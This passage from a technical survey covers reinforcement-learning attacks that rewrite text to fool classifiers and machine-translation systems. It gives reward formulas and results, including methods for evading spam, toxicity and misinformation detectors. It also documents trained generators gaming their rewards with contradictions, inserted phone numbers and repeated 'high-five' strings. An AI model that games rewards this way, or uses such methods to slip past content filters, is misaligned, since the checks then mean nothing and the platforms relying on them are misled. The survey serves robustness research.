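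*Fast, fluent, fooling. Teaching machines to mislead text classifiers* (Maciąg, 2024) proposes the weighted harmonic mean as a compromise. With equal weights, it combines an attack score $a$ and a similarity score $s$ as $2as/(a+s)$, which is low if either score is low. A list of words with $a = 1$ and $s = 0.1$ would get 0.18, compared with 0.55 under the ordinary average. But "a slow film without any charm" would still get 0.90, because both its scores are high. Maciąg found that existing measures of meaning often miss negations and contradictions, and suggests adding an entailment model, much as Roth and colleagues did. Weighted trade-offs are still used, as in the reward in *RL-ATTACK*, which balances attack strength against similarity with an adjustable weight.

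### Success before and after training

Roth and colleagues trained on 2,972 movie-review extracts from Rotten Tomatoes and 1,370 sentences from Financial PhraseBank, a collection of financial news. They tested on another 359 extracts from Rotten Tomatoes and 159 sentences from Financial PhraseBank. A test sentence counts as a success if at least one of 48 candidates passes all five tests and changes the target's label.

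They tried four ways of producing the candidates. Sampling draws each word at random according to the generator's probabilities. Beam search looks for the 48 most probable sentences. Two further versions divide the beam search into 6 or 48 groups and penalise groups for repeating each other. They also trained at two temperatures, where the higher one makes the training samples more random. The table gives success rates in percent:

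| Candidates from | Financial PhraseBank, before | After, low temp. | After, high temp. | Rotten Tomatoes, before | After, low temp. | After, high temp. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 20.8 | 72.3 | 83.6 | 30.6 | 41.8 | 46.8 |
| Beam search | 11.3 | 82.4 | 88.1 | 14.5 | 85.5 | 85.5 |
| Beam search, 6 groups | 13.2 | 79.3 | 79.9 | 20.6 | 43.2 | 57.7 |
| Beam search, 48 groups | 21.4 | 76.1 | 77.4 | 24.5 | 66.0 | 37.3 |

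The paper's text gives lower maximums than the table, 61.9 and 82.0 percent, but its comparison with word edits repeats the table's figures. In that comparison, the generator did well for the small number of queries it used.

Beam search was the worst decoding method before training and the best after it. It picks the paraphraser's most probable rewrites, which before training are near-copies of the original that rarely fool the classifier. Training changes which rewrites are most probable. Beam search's rise from 14.5 to 85.5 percent success on Rotten Tomatoes therefore overstates what training adds for an attacker who can choose the decoding method. The best success rate across methods still rose from 30.6 to 85.5 percent on Rotten Tomatoes and from 21.4 to 88.1 percent on Financial PhraseBank.

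Each figure after training comes from the best of three runs with different random seeds, chosen on validation data. The runs varied a lot, and Roth and colleagues mention that some failed to train properly. This may explain odd results such as the fall from 66.0 to 37.3 percent between temperatures in the last row. All the gains were statistically significant, but significance for a selected run doesn't measure how often an attacker's new run would work.

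Results on a third dataset are more reliable because they are averaged over three seeds. The target classifier sorts questions by the kind of answer they expect, such as a person or a place. Training raised the attack's success rate from 42.2 to 95.8 percent against BERT and from 47.4 to 97.9 percent against DistilBERT. But some of the successful paraphrases changed the question's meaning. "Where does one find Rider College?" became "How does one find Rider College?", which no longer clearly asks for a place.

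The most successful method did not give the most varied candidates. Roth and colleagues measured variety by clustering the candidates by meaning and counting the clusters. Beam search with 6 groups gave the most variety, and they judged it the best compromise overall. With 48 groups, many candidates were ungrammatical and resembled each other. Sampling gave the least variety, and the number of distinct word pairs it produced fell during training, a mild form of the mode collapse that ended Wong's experiments.

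### What the generator learned to do

Early versions of the reward had more holes, and Roth and colleagues list what the generator did with them. One of their examples is a review of the film *Safe Conduct*, which calls it "ambitious and well-intentioned" but says that it "fails to hit the entertainment bull's-eye". The generator's tricks included the following:

| Trick | Change to the review | Change in length |
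|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | "fails to hit" becomes "hit" | 9 characters shorter |
| Truncation | Ends after "well-intentioned" | 43 shorter |
| Very short sentence | Only "safe conduct." remains | 82 shorter |
| Contrast phrases | Starts with "although", ends with "nonetheless" | 22 longer |
| Phone numbers | Adds "888-739-5110" twice | 26 longer |
| Padding | Adds "and" six times | 24 longer |
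| Double negative | "fails to fail to hit" | 8 longer |

The generator also changed capitalization, swapped in odd Unicode characters, switched a word into French and added the question "but why?". Some of its other changes were genuine paraphrases or replaced words with synonyms.

Only two of the tricks led to new tests. The length limit was added to stop very short sentences, and it also rules out the truncation in the table. The ban on words such as "nonetheless" was added to stop contrast phrases. The phone numbers and the padding fit within the length limit, so only the similarity and acceptability tests could reject them. Roth and colleagues accept that some bad rewrites get through, but argue that the reward can still work if such rewrites remain rare.

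The paraphraser still softened reviews after the ban on contrast phrases. Another review complains of "unlikable characters" and "quirky hipness". After training, all eight beam-search candidates that the paper prints for it keep the complaint and add "but there is something", or a cut-off version of it. This softens the review much as "nonetheless" would, but the ban doesn't cover it.

For a news item about a company cutting up to ten jobs, most of the printed beam-search candidates say that the company will "see success" or "find success" in doing so. Most of those generated with 6 groups say that it will "benefit". Roth and colleagues found such stock phrases across many outputs. The generator had learned which words change the target's prediction and inserted them wherever it could, instead of finding a paraphrase to suit each sentence. Maciąg also found that trained paraphrasers settle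 on a narrow range of rewrites, which makes the examples less useful for retraining a classifier.

The contradiction test can't reliably catch these additions. A company can cut ten jobs and benefit from it, so a rewrite that adds the benefit doesn't contradict the original. Investors might reasonably read the rewrite as better news. Annotators found that only 59 percent of the generator's rewrites of financial news kept the original label.

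### Entailment in both directions

A stricter test would require each sentence to follow from the other. Nighojkar and Licato (2021) call this mutual implication in *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task*. "The company will cut ten jobs" follows from "the company will benefit from cutting ten jobs", but not the other way round, so the pair would fail.

Kassem and Saad (2024), in *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*, use a mutual implication score in the reward for TPRL (Targeted Paraphrasing via Reinforcement Learning). They chose it because embedding-based scores such as BERTScore rate "I bought an iPad" and "I bought a laptop" as very similar. They describe TPRL as the first use of reinforcement learning with a language model to write natural adversarial examples, but Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues had presented an early version of their gated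 reward in 2022, in *A Multi-Faceted Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*.

TPRL's generator is FLAN-T5, a version of T5 that Google trained to follow instructions. Kassem and Saad first trained it to paraphrase. They collected 560,550 sentence pairs from seven datasets and kept 96,073 after removing pairs that differed in meaning, shared too many words or kept the shared words in much the same order. This filtering favours more extensive rewording than Parrot's, which tends to produce near-copies.

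The reward is

$$r = 0.5\,\big(1 - F_y(x')\big) + 0.5\,MI(x,x'), \qquad MI(x,x') = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[E(x \Rightarrow x') + E(x' \Rightarrow x)\big],$$

where $E(x \Rightarrow x')$ is an entailment model's probability that $x'$ follows from $x$. A drift penalty, with a weight of 0.2, applies at each token.

This reward is a weighted sum, so a gain in one term can again offset a loss in another. A faithful paraphrase that leaves the target undecided, with $F_y = 0.5$, scores 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. A rewrite that completely fools the target but adds a claim, so that entailment holds in only one direction, scores 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 as well. Averaging the two directions gives half credit when only one holds, whereas Nighojkar and Licato's definition requires both.

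After training, Kassem and Saad discard any rewrite with a mutual-implication score below 0.5 and use the rest to retrain classifiers. One-way entailment gives a score of about 0.5, so some rewrites that add or drop a claim may pass. They acknowledge that using a single reward for two goals is a limitation, and suggest training methods that handle several goals separately.

### Proximal policy optimisation

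TPRL replaces REINFORCE with a form of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed to prevent excessively large updates. For each sampled token, PPO computes the ratio $q_t$ between the token's probability under the generator being updated and its probability under the generator that wrote the sample. It then maximises

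$$\min\big(q_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(q_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big).$$

The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better the result was than expected, and "clip" replaces any ratio outside the given range with the nearest limit.

Suppose $\epsilon = 0.2$ and a token has an advantage of 2. Raising its probability by 20 percent gives 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. Raising it by 50 percent would give 3.0 without the limit, but the formula takes the smaller number, 2.4, so the larger increase adds nothing. For a token with an advantage of −2, lowering the probability by more than 20 percent also adds nothing. But if the update has mistakenly raised that token's probability by 50 percent, the formula gives −3.0, not −2.4, so lowering the probability again still improves the result.

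The printed TPRL formula multiplies by the advantage only after taking the minimum, which would put no limit on how far an update could lower a token's probability. This is probably a misprint, because Kassem and Saad trained with a standard software library.

PPO limits how far each update moves the generator from its previous version, but many small steps could still take it far from where it started. The drift penalty limits that total change by comparing the generator with the original paraphraser throughout training. TPRL's variant of PPO also restricts the generator to its more probable words, which makes it less likely to produce gibberish samples.

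PPO did not always make training reliable. On the hate-speech dataset, the generator trained against the basic version of BERT never learned to attack it, and its rewards stayed low.

### Results on four tasks

Kassem and Saad tested TPRL on sentiment analysis, news topics, hate speech and offensive tweets, using five datasets and five classifiers. The table gives each classifier's average accuracy, in percent, on rewrites from three sources, before and after retraining on rewrites from the same source:

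| Classifier | Paraphraser before RL | After retraining | TPRL | After retraining | StyleAdv | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 64.4 | 66.2 | 34.8 | 42.3 | 30.6 | 54.3 |
| BERT-large | 64.9 | 64.4 | 41.5 | 44.4 | 30.0 | 51.7 |
| RoBERTa-base | 67.5 | 67.3 | 37.3 | 43.4 | 29.3 | 57.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.8 | 90.2 | 40.3 | 49.2 | 28.0 | 52.3 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 63.4 | 64.8 | 34.7 | 47.8 | 36.8 | 45.3 |

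Reinforcement learning made the paraphraser's attacks much stronger. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the untrained paraphraser's rewrites failed the mutual-implication filter on three of the datasets, so the averages may not cover the same texts. StyleAdv's attacks were even stronger against four of the five classifiers, but many of its successful rewrites probably changed the text's correct label.

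In a small human evaluation on movie reviews, annotators accepted 72 percent of 36 TPRL rewrites, 51.5 percent of 33 SCPN rewrites and 32.2 percent of 31 StyleAdv rewrites. According to the paper, the annotators compared sentiment, but under its printed instructions they were to judge whether two sentences had the same meaning and to count partial equivalence as a yes.

A rewrite can meet such a standard and still change the meaning, as one of TPRL's examples shows. A reviewer tired of repeated ideas in films wrote that *The Bourne Identity* proves "a fresh take is always possible". TPRL changed this to "you dont need to reinvent the wheel". Both versions praise the film, so the label stays the same, but the reason for the praise is nearly reversed.

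Retraining classifiers on TPRL's rewrites raised their accuracy on new TPRL rewrites by about 8 points on average, but every classifier still got more than half of them wrong. Retraining on StyleAdv's rewrites raised accuracy against StyleAdv by more, about 21 points, but lowered accuracy on ordinary text in all but one of the reported cases, which mislabelled training examples could explain.

Retraining on TPRL's rewrites, however, raised accuracy on ordinary text in 19 of the 23 combinations of classifier and dataset. The average change over all 23 was a gain of 0.5 points. The largest gain was 2.8 points, for DeBERTa on hate speech, and the largest loss was 1.4 points, for RoBERTa-large on offensive tweets. Kassem and Saad retrained with only one random seed, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

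It is also unclear how much of the gain came from attacking the classifier. On the nine combinations where the untrained paraphraser also supplied usable examples, TPRL's advantage over it averaged 0.3 points. On one movie-review dataset, Kassem and Saad also retrained each of the five classifiers on rewrites aimed at the others, and every classifier reached its highest accuracy with rewrites aimed at a different one. Each had up to four such alternatives, so chance alone would tend to put one of them first. But if TPRL mainly repaired a classifier's own weaknesses, rewrites aimed at that classifier should have helped it most.

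## Rewriting sentences so that machine translation fails

Changing the input to a translation system usually changes its output, whether or not the system has made a mistake. For example, some of the inputs that the GAN search tried on Google Translate changed the translation without revealing an error. Before training a generator against a translation system, an attacker therefore needs a definition of failure that a program can compute.

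### Comparing the damage on both sides

Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, require an attack to preserve the meaning of the source text and destroy the meaning of the translation. Let $y$ be a human reference translation, $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ the system's translations of the original and the rewrite, and $s$ a similarity score from 0 to 1. The relative fall in the translation's score is

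$$d = \max\Big(0,\ \frac{s(y, f(x)) - s(y, f(x'))}{s(y, f(x))}\Big),$$

and the attack succeeds if

$$s(x,x') + d > 1.$$

The translation must lose more than the source did. An attack that changes nothing scores exactly 1, so a score below 1 is worse than doing nothing.

Human ratings are the best source of $s$, but slow and expensive. Among automatic scores, Michel and colleagues recommend chrF, which compares short sequences of characters. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.59 in French and 0.50 in English, compared with 0.42 and 0.36 for BLEU, which compares sequences of words.

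They then tested a gradient attack similar to HotFlip, replacing three words per sentence under different rules. Against an LSTM that translates French into English, the average results were as follows:

| Allowed replacements | Source similarity | Relative fall, $d$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 0.74 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| One of the 10 nearest words by embedding | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| A misspelling of the same word | 0.87 | 0.24 | 1.10 |

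Only the misspellings did better than leaving the text alone. chrF is somewhat biased towards them, because a misspelled word shares more characters with the original than a synonym does.

One of the paper's examples shows how rough the score is. The attack misspelled two words in "C'était en Juillet 1969" ("It was in July 1969"). This lowered the source similarity to 0.54, although a French reader would still understand the sentence. The translation became "This is. in 1969", which leaves out the month, but its chrF score against the reference did not fall, so $d$ was 0.

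### When the old reference no longer fits

The criterion compares the new translation with a reference for the old sentence. *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can count a correct translation as an error and miss a real error. In one Chinese sentence, a small edit changed "high and new technologies" to "high-level leadership". The system translated the new phrase correctly, but the BLEU score against the old reference fell from 39 to 3. In an English sentence about Biden and the election, changing "win" to "lost" left Google Translate's Chinese translation unchanged. This is a serious error, but the translation still matches the old reference, so $d$ is 0.

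Zhang and colleagues instead translate each sentence into the other language and back. With $g$ as the system that translates back, the effect of the attack is

$$E(x,x') = s\big(x, g(f(x))\big) - s\big(x', g(f(x'))\big).$$

This compares the rewrite only with its own round-trip translation, so the rewrite may change the original sentence's meaning. But the error may come from the backward system $g$ instead of the target. *Generating Authentic Adversarial Examples beyond Meaning-preserving with Doubly Round-trip Translation* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2022) shows a case in which the target translated the edited sentence well, but $g$ translated the result back badly.

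To address this, they run a second round trip that starts from the translation, $f(x')$. If $f(x')$ comes back largely intact, they conclude that $g$ handled it well and attribute the first error to the target. The second trip also passes through the target, so it is not an independent check on $g$. Their threshold for the first error is also very low for Chinese to English, where a relative fall of just over 1 percent is enough.

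Outdated reference translations can also harm training. When Michel and colleagues trained the French-to-English system only on attacked sentences paired with the original references, its chrF on ordinary text fell from 55.7 to 53.4 with unrestricted word replacements, but only to 55.6 with misspellings. They attribute the larger drop to sentences whose original translation was no longer correct.

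### An agent that edits tokens

Zou, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation*, used reinforcement learning to train an agent that attacks translation systems. The agent edits existing sentences, moving through the source text from left to right and deciding at each token whether to replace it. The replacement comes from a list of at most 12 tokens with similar embeddings. The agent is an actor-critic model, in which the actor makes these decisions and the critic predicts the reward still to come. During an attack, the agent makes an edit only if the critic's prediction is positive.

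A discriminator helps preserve meaning by learning to distinguish genuine pairs of source sentences and reference translations from pairs in which the agent has edited the source. At each step, the agent receives a reward of half the discriminator's confidence for an edited sentence that still passes as a match for its reference. If the discriminator rejects every sentence in a batch of 50, the episode ends with a reward of −1. If any sentences still pass at the end, the agent also receives ten times their relative fall in BLEU.

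The table compares the agent with gradient search on Chinese-to-English translation. Human readers rated how similar the edited sentences were to the originals on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Target | BLEU before | After agent | Similarity | After gradient search | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, whole words | 41.2 | 33.7 | 3.73 | 33.5 | 3.23 |
| Transformer, word pieces | 44.1 | 35.5 | 3.79 | 35.5 | 3.88 |
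| Recurrent network, word pieces | 40.9 | 31.6 | 3.81 | 32.9 | 3.79 |

The agent preserved clearly more meaning on the first target but differed little on the other two. Its main advantage was speed after training, which took about 30 hours on one GPU. In one successful attack, it replaced a Chinese suffix meaning "person" with another that Zou and colleagues describe as equivalent. In the resulting translation, the Yemeni authorities had detained "the victim" instead of the people involved in the crime.

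An agent trained against the recurrent network lowered the word-piece Transformer's score to 33.1, further than the agent trained against that Transformer did. The first agent may have learned edits that lower the scores of translation systems in general.

### Five rewards for a rewriter

In *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026) trained a generator that rewrites whole texts. They started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta, and trained a small set of added weights. They prompted the model to make each text harder to translate while keeping its meaning as far as possible, and suggested idioms, wordplay and nested clauses. They wanted harder test sets because current systems do too well on the existing ones.

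The main reward uses CometKiwi, a model that estimates the quality of a translation by comparing it with its source, without a reference. Zogaj and colleagues call its scores COMET, and higher scores mean better translations. If $Q$ is the score, $x$ the original and $x'$ the rewrite, the reward for difficulty is

$$r_{td} = \mathrm{clip}\big(5\,(Q(x) - Q(x')),\ -2,\ 2\big).$$

The total reward adds four other terms:

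$$r = r_{td} + 0.4\,r_{len} + 0.8\,r_{sem} + 0.5\,r_{cola} + 0.2\,r_{lt}.$$

- The length term, $r_{len}$, is highest when the rewrite has about as many words as the original. It is −2 if the rewrite is less than half or more than twice as long.
- The similarity term, $r_{sem}$, is 0.5 if the embeddings of the two texts have a cosine similarity of at least 0.70, and −0.5 otherwise.
- The acceptability term, $r_{cola}$, runs from −1 to 1 and comes from a classifier trained to recognise well-formed sentences.
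- The grammar term, $r_{lt}$, is $1 - 2\log(1+e)$, where $e$ is the number of errors that a grammar checker finds. It can't fall below −2.

The difficulty reward depends only on how well each text translates, so a rewrite about a different subject could also earn it. Only the similarity term ties the rewrite to the original's meaning, and Zogaj and colleagues included it mainly to discourage mode collapse and reward hacking. They write that "semantic faithfulness is not an explicit objective". In an earlier version, the reward increased with similarity, but the generator made only minimal edits and collapsed sooner.

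### Group-relative policy optimisation

PPO normally needs a critic, often about as large as the generator, to predict the expected reward. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to train a language model on mathematics without one. The generator writes a group of outputs for the same input, and each output's advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

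Every token in the output gets this advantage, and the rest of the update works as in PPO, including the limit on the size of each step. The group's average reward is the baseline. Dividing by the standard deviation puts all groups on the same scale, so small differences in reward can count as much as large ones.

Suppose the generator produces four rewrites of one sentence. The numbers below are invented. The length, acceptability and grammar terms are the same for all four rewrites, so subtracting the average cancels them.

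| Rewrite | Fall in quality | Similarity at least 0.70? | Difficulty plus similarity reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | Yes | 0.0 + 0.4 = 0.4 | −1.30 |
| B | 0.10 | Yes | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 | 0.56 |
| C | 0.20 | No | 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 | −0.56 |
| D | 0.30 | No | 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1 | 1.30 |

A rewritten sentence loses 0.8 points if it falls below the similarity threshold. It gains 0.05 for each 0.01 drop in translation quality, so a further drop of 0.16 makes up for the loss, as long as the other terms stay the same and the total drop is under 0.40, where the clip applies. Translation quality drops 0.10 more for C than for B, which isn't enough. It drops 0.20 more for D, so training favours D most, although D is furthest from what the attacker asked for. Under Roth and colleagues' gate, both C and D would have received no reward.

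If all four rewrites had passed the similarity test, the test would have had no effect on training, because its reward would have cancelled out too.

Shao and colleagues' method also includes the usual drift penalty. But in the formula Zogaj and colleagues print, the penalty measures drift only from the recent version of the generator that wrote the samples. If they trained with that formula, the penalty did not penalize drift from the original Llama.

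### "High-five" and the choice of checkpoint

Zogaj and colleagues show how the generator's rewrite of one text changed during training. The original was "This will be the year that Guinness loses its cool. Cheers to that!" At step 500, the generator wrote a wordy paraphrase about an "iconic stout's mystique". At step 2,000, it wrote "This'll be the year Guinness gets its mojo whacked", followed by an invitation to raise a glass. By step 2,500, the rewrite ended in "high-five to that!", and at step 3,000 it consisted of "high-five" seven times, joined by dashes.

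The reported scores help explain why the reward didn't prevent this. Averaged over the two translation systems used in training, quality fell by about 0.08 for the "mojo" version and 0.30 for the repeated "high-five". If the first passed the similarity test and the second failed it, they received about 0.8 and 1.1 points, respectively, from the translation and similarity terms. The repeated "high-five" also avoided the length penalty, because its seven words were just over half of the original's 13. A low acceptability score could have cancelled out its higher score on the other terms, but the generator converged on such strings anyway.

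The same thing happened across the whole dataset. Zogaj and colleagues reduced words to their dictionary forms and counted the most common word pairs. The most common pair was "go to" in the original texts, with 29 occurrences, and "high high" at step 3,500, with 1,965.

They therefore chose the generator from step 2,000, before naturalness and variety fell sharply, although the translation scores mostly kept falling after that. Stock phrases had already begun to appear by then. "Low key", "real deal" and "dead set" each occurred 27 or 28 times, though none was among the five most common word pairs in the original texts.

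### Translation quality before and after training

The training texts came from WMT25, the 2025 test set of the Conference on Machine Translation. The reward used Italian translations from two fairly small systems, NLLB and Helsinki. Zogaj and colleagues also trained a version with a different reward, Sentinel, which predicts difficulty from the source text alone. Lower scores mean harder texts on both measures:

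| WMT25 | Original | Llama, prompted only | Trained on Sentinel | Trained on COMET, both systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET, both systems | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Sentinel | −1.56 | −1.62 | −2.01 | −1.95 |
| Grammar errors per text | 3.45 | 1.06 | 0.88 | 1.36 |

Asking Llama for harder text made its rewrites longer and more elaborate, but no harder to translate, as measured by COMET. The version trained with Sentinel learned to join sentences into very long ones. This improved its reward by lowering the Sentinel score, but the translations scored slightly higher on COMET than those of the originals.

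The fall from 0.63 to 0.48 has a similar weakness, because the generator was trained on WMT25 texts and its reward came from the same scorer and translation systems. But the generator also lowered COMET from 0.74 to 0.54 on WMT24, which it had not seen in training, while the prompted model's rewrites scored 0.76. On the test sets from 2019 to 2023, COMET fell from 0.82–0.85 to 0.61–0.63.

### The human study

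Human ratings are better evidence, since they were not part of the reward. Ten native German speakers rated 50 WMT25 texts and their rewrites, each with a German translation by NLLB. Each annotator saw 30 of the texts, which gave 300 ratings per version. The average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 100, were as follows:

| Version | Grammar | Naturalness | Translation quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.8 | 67.1 | 56.5 |
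| Llama, prompted only | 74.8 | 64.4 | 57.6 |
| Trained generator | 67.1 | 60.0 | 41.3 |

Translation quality fell by 15 points, even though the training used only Italian. This is good evidence that the rewrites are harder for NLLB to translate, and not just according to COMET. But NLLB was one of the two systems used in training, so the study doesn't show that the rewrites are harder for other systems to translate.

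Naturalness fell by 7 points, although an automatic judge's scores for it had risen from 82 to 87. The judge was the original Llama, which was also the generator's starting model.

Zogaj and colleagues argue that lower fluency alone does not explain the worse translations, because translation quality correlated only weakly with grammar (0.17) and naturalness (0.20) among the trained generator's rewrites. But with 50 texts, the true correlation with grammar could plausibly be as high as about 0.4. And if nearly all the rewrites were somewhat unnatural, that could have made all their translations worse without producing a correlation.

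Annotators judged each translation against the English text beside it, but did not rate whether the rewrites preserved the original meaning. A rewrite could therefore change the subject and still count as hard to translate. For example, one original calls Meghan's rebranding "another valiant attempt to flog poshness to the little people", which is about selling luxury to ordinary people. The generator changed this to "another swell shot at slumming it with the common folk", which is about living like them.

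### Hard sentences without a trained generator

A prompted model can do better than Llama did here if it is given the translations. *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts* (Zouhar, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has a language model query the target system repeatedly and revise the text after each translation. The resulting texts were also harder for other systems and in other languages, but each new text needs its own series of queries.

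Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, use gradients from the scorer Sentinel to replace tokens one at a time, then run a second search to make the result more fluent. They evaluate the texts with other scorers because using Sentinel again would be circular. The average xCOMET score across five languages and three translation systems, including Google's Gemini-3-Flash, fell from 0.93 to 0.82. When they simply asked a 72-billion-parameter model to replace two words, the score fell to 0.86.

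Human readers noticed the damage to the English more than the damage to the translations. On a five-point scale, their ratings fell from 4.0 to 2.4 for grammar and from 4.4 to 2.8 for plausibility, but only from 3.8 to 3.4 for translation quality. The search is slow, taking about 204 GPU hours for 700 texts, or 17 minutes each.

Its objective does not reward similarity to the original. In one example, "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today" became "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today". On Michel and colleagues' scale, a reader would give the pair a similarity of 0. Since $d$ can't exceed 1, the rewrite would not meet their criterion for a successful attack even if its translation were completely wrong.

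## Reinforcement learning that chooses word edits

A trained attacker can learn which words to change and what to replace them with, rather than writing the whole sentence. Zou and colleagues' agent for attacking translation systems worked this way, as do several attacks on classifiers. In reinforcement learning terms, the attacker observes a state (such as the current text), takes an action (an edit) and receives a reward, usually a fall in the target's confidence. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state.

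Zang, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Attack*, used a very small policy that consists, for each text, of one set of probabilities for choosing which word to replace and another set for each word's possible substitutes. A word's substitutes all start out equally likely. The attack samples replacements for up to a quarter of the words, makes them one at a time, and updates the probabilities with REINFORCE. Against a sentiment classifier, it averaged 84 queries per text, compared with 366 for a genetic search using the same substitutes. It had a much smaller advantage over a greedy search, averaging 93 queries to the greedy search's 101 when both used the same substitutes.

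The attack history that Zang and colleagues describe learning from covers only a single text, and the probabilities are reset to equal for the next one. Only their label-only version reuses a policy, which they train beforehand on a substitute classifier. ReinforceBug, XARELLO and RL-ATTACK apply what they learn on one text to later texts.

### ReinforceBug: one policy for a whole collection

In *ReinforceBug*, Sabir, Babar and Gaire trained a policy to attack a whole collection of texts at once. Its state is a list of the collection's most frequent words, keeping only those whose deletion changes the target's confidence. Each action selects a word from the list, one of 14 operations, and one of the replacements that the operation offers. The operations include misspelling the word, replacing it with a synonym, and adding a related word, as when "my family" became "my family relatives". The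 edit then applies to every text that contains the word, except texts that already fool the target.

The attack never edits certain words, such as web addresses, because a spam message with a broken link no longer serves its purpose. An edited text must also have a USE similarity above 0.60 and stay within limits on spelling and grammar errors.

An edit that lowers the target's confidence without fooling it earns the relative fall since the previous edit. Once the confidence in the correct label drops below a set threshold, the reward becomes

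$$r = \frac{d + s}{e_{\text{spell}} + e_{\text{gram}} + p},$$

where $d$ is the relative fall in confidence since the original text, $s$ is the similarity, the two $e$ terms are errors per word, and $p$ is the share of words changed. The policy receives the average over the texts that the action edits.

Dividing by the errors makes this reward vary widely. Suppose $d$ is 0.6, $s$ is 0.9 and the attack has changed one word in a 100-word text. If the text has no errors, the reward is 1.5/0.01 = 150. If it has five, the reward is 1.5/0.06 = 25. As printed, the formula also counts errors already in the original, so the reward for the same edit can be six times as large in a clean text as in one with five errors. This is awkward for a method designed for noisy text such as tweets.

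The policy also can't use context, because its state contains no sentences. It can't distinguish "like" as a verb from "like" as a preposition in a particular text, so only the tests on the edited text can reject a replacement that doesn't fit.

Sabir and colleagues trained the policy with PPO and then tested it on new texts. The targets were convolutional and recurrent networks, since BERT did poorly on their noisy datasets. The success rates were:

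| Texts | ReinforceBug | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email spam | 31.8% | 21.0% | 42.4% |
| Twitter spam | 12.7% | 12.6% | 64.7% |
| Yelp reviews | 46.2% | 39.3% | 50.4% |
| Toxic comments | 30.2% | 16.1% | 34.0% |

ReinforceBug took half to two thirds as long as TextFooler on these texts, not counting training. The paper reports that ReinforceBug's average lead over TextFooler was 10 points, but the lead is 8 points when calculated from the table and 7 when calculated from the figures for the training texts. The paper also says that TextBugger changed more than 59 percent of words, but the average in its tables is about 30 percent.

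The edited texts often fooled other networks trained for the same task, with an average success rate of 46 percent for ReinforceBug and 37 percent for TextFooler. ReinforceBug's rates ranged from 16 percent on one email filter to 72 percent on one toxicity classifier. Some of these texts may have been misclassified even before they were edited, because the paper does not mention excluding such cases and one of the toxicity classifiers had a balanced accuracy of only 69 percent.

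### XARELLO: learning one target's weaknesses

*Know Thine Enemy* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) models an attacker who keeps posting to the same platform and learns what gets past its misinformation detector. The paper's system, XARELLO, adapts to the detector on one set of texts and then attacks new ones without further learning.

The state is the current text and the target's decision on the original text. An action replaces one token with one of 20 candidates that BERT suggests for that position. An edit that changes the decision earns a reward of 1. Any other edit to a real token earns a reward equal to how far it moved the target's score towards a different decision, which is negative if the score moved the other way.

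XARELLO uses Q-learning instead of a policy gradient. A network estimates $Q(s,a)$, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and training moves the estimate towards

$$r + 0.5\,\max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward and $s'$ is the edited text. One of the paper's examples is the false claim "Drinking orange juice causes DEATH!". With invented scores, changing "causes" to "provokes" might lower the target's score for "not credible" from 0.95 to 0.80. Changing "Drinking" to "Consuming" might lower it to 0.60, and changing "provokes" to "brings" might then flip the decision. The rewards are 0.15, 0.20 and 1. If these are the best edits available, the last is worth 1, the second is worth 0.20 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.70, and the first is worth 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.50. A greedy search would judge the first edit by its 0.15 alone.

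The network scores every possible edit in one pass, up to 512 × 20 = 10,240 edits for a long text. XARELLO sends only the best one to the target, whereas TextFooler queries the target about each synonym that passes its filters. During adaptation, XARELLO's edits are all random at first, and 10 percent are random later. It can make five attempts at each text, with up to five edits per attempt, and the text is reset between attempts. In the attack phase, it makes more and longer attempts, up to 200 queries for a short text, and discourages edits that it has already tried. It then needs only the target's label, not its scores, to determine when to stop.

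Przybyła and colleagues also ran XARELLO without adapting it first. Against BERT, adaptation had the following effect on the share of texts whose label changed and on the average number of queries:

| Texts | Label changed, not adapted | Adapted | Queries, not adapted | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with evidence | 86.2% | 99.5% | 74 | 7 |
| Propaganda in news | 76.9% | 96.2% | 90 | 30 |
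| Twitter threads | 33.3% | 43.6% | 764 | 632 |
| News articles | 56.0% | 58.3% | 600 | 564 |

On short texts, enough attempts with BERT's candidates usually changed the label, and adaptation helped most by reducing the number of queries. Adaptation helped little with news articles, probably because five edits seldom change the label of a long article, so XARELLO had few successes to learn from.

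After training on propaganda texts, XARELLO often replaced loaded words with "new" or "big", and it changed "his aggressive behaviour" to "his own behaviour". Loaded language is part of what a propaganda detector is meant to detect, so some of these edits may have removed the propaganda. XARELLO also replaces pieces of words, and in one case it changed "continuing to spread and worsen" to "continuing to slow and badn".

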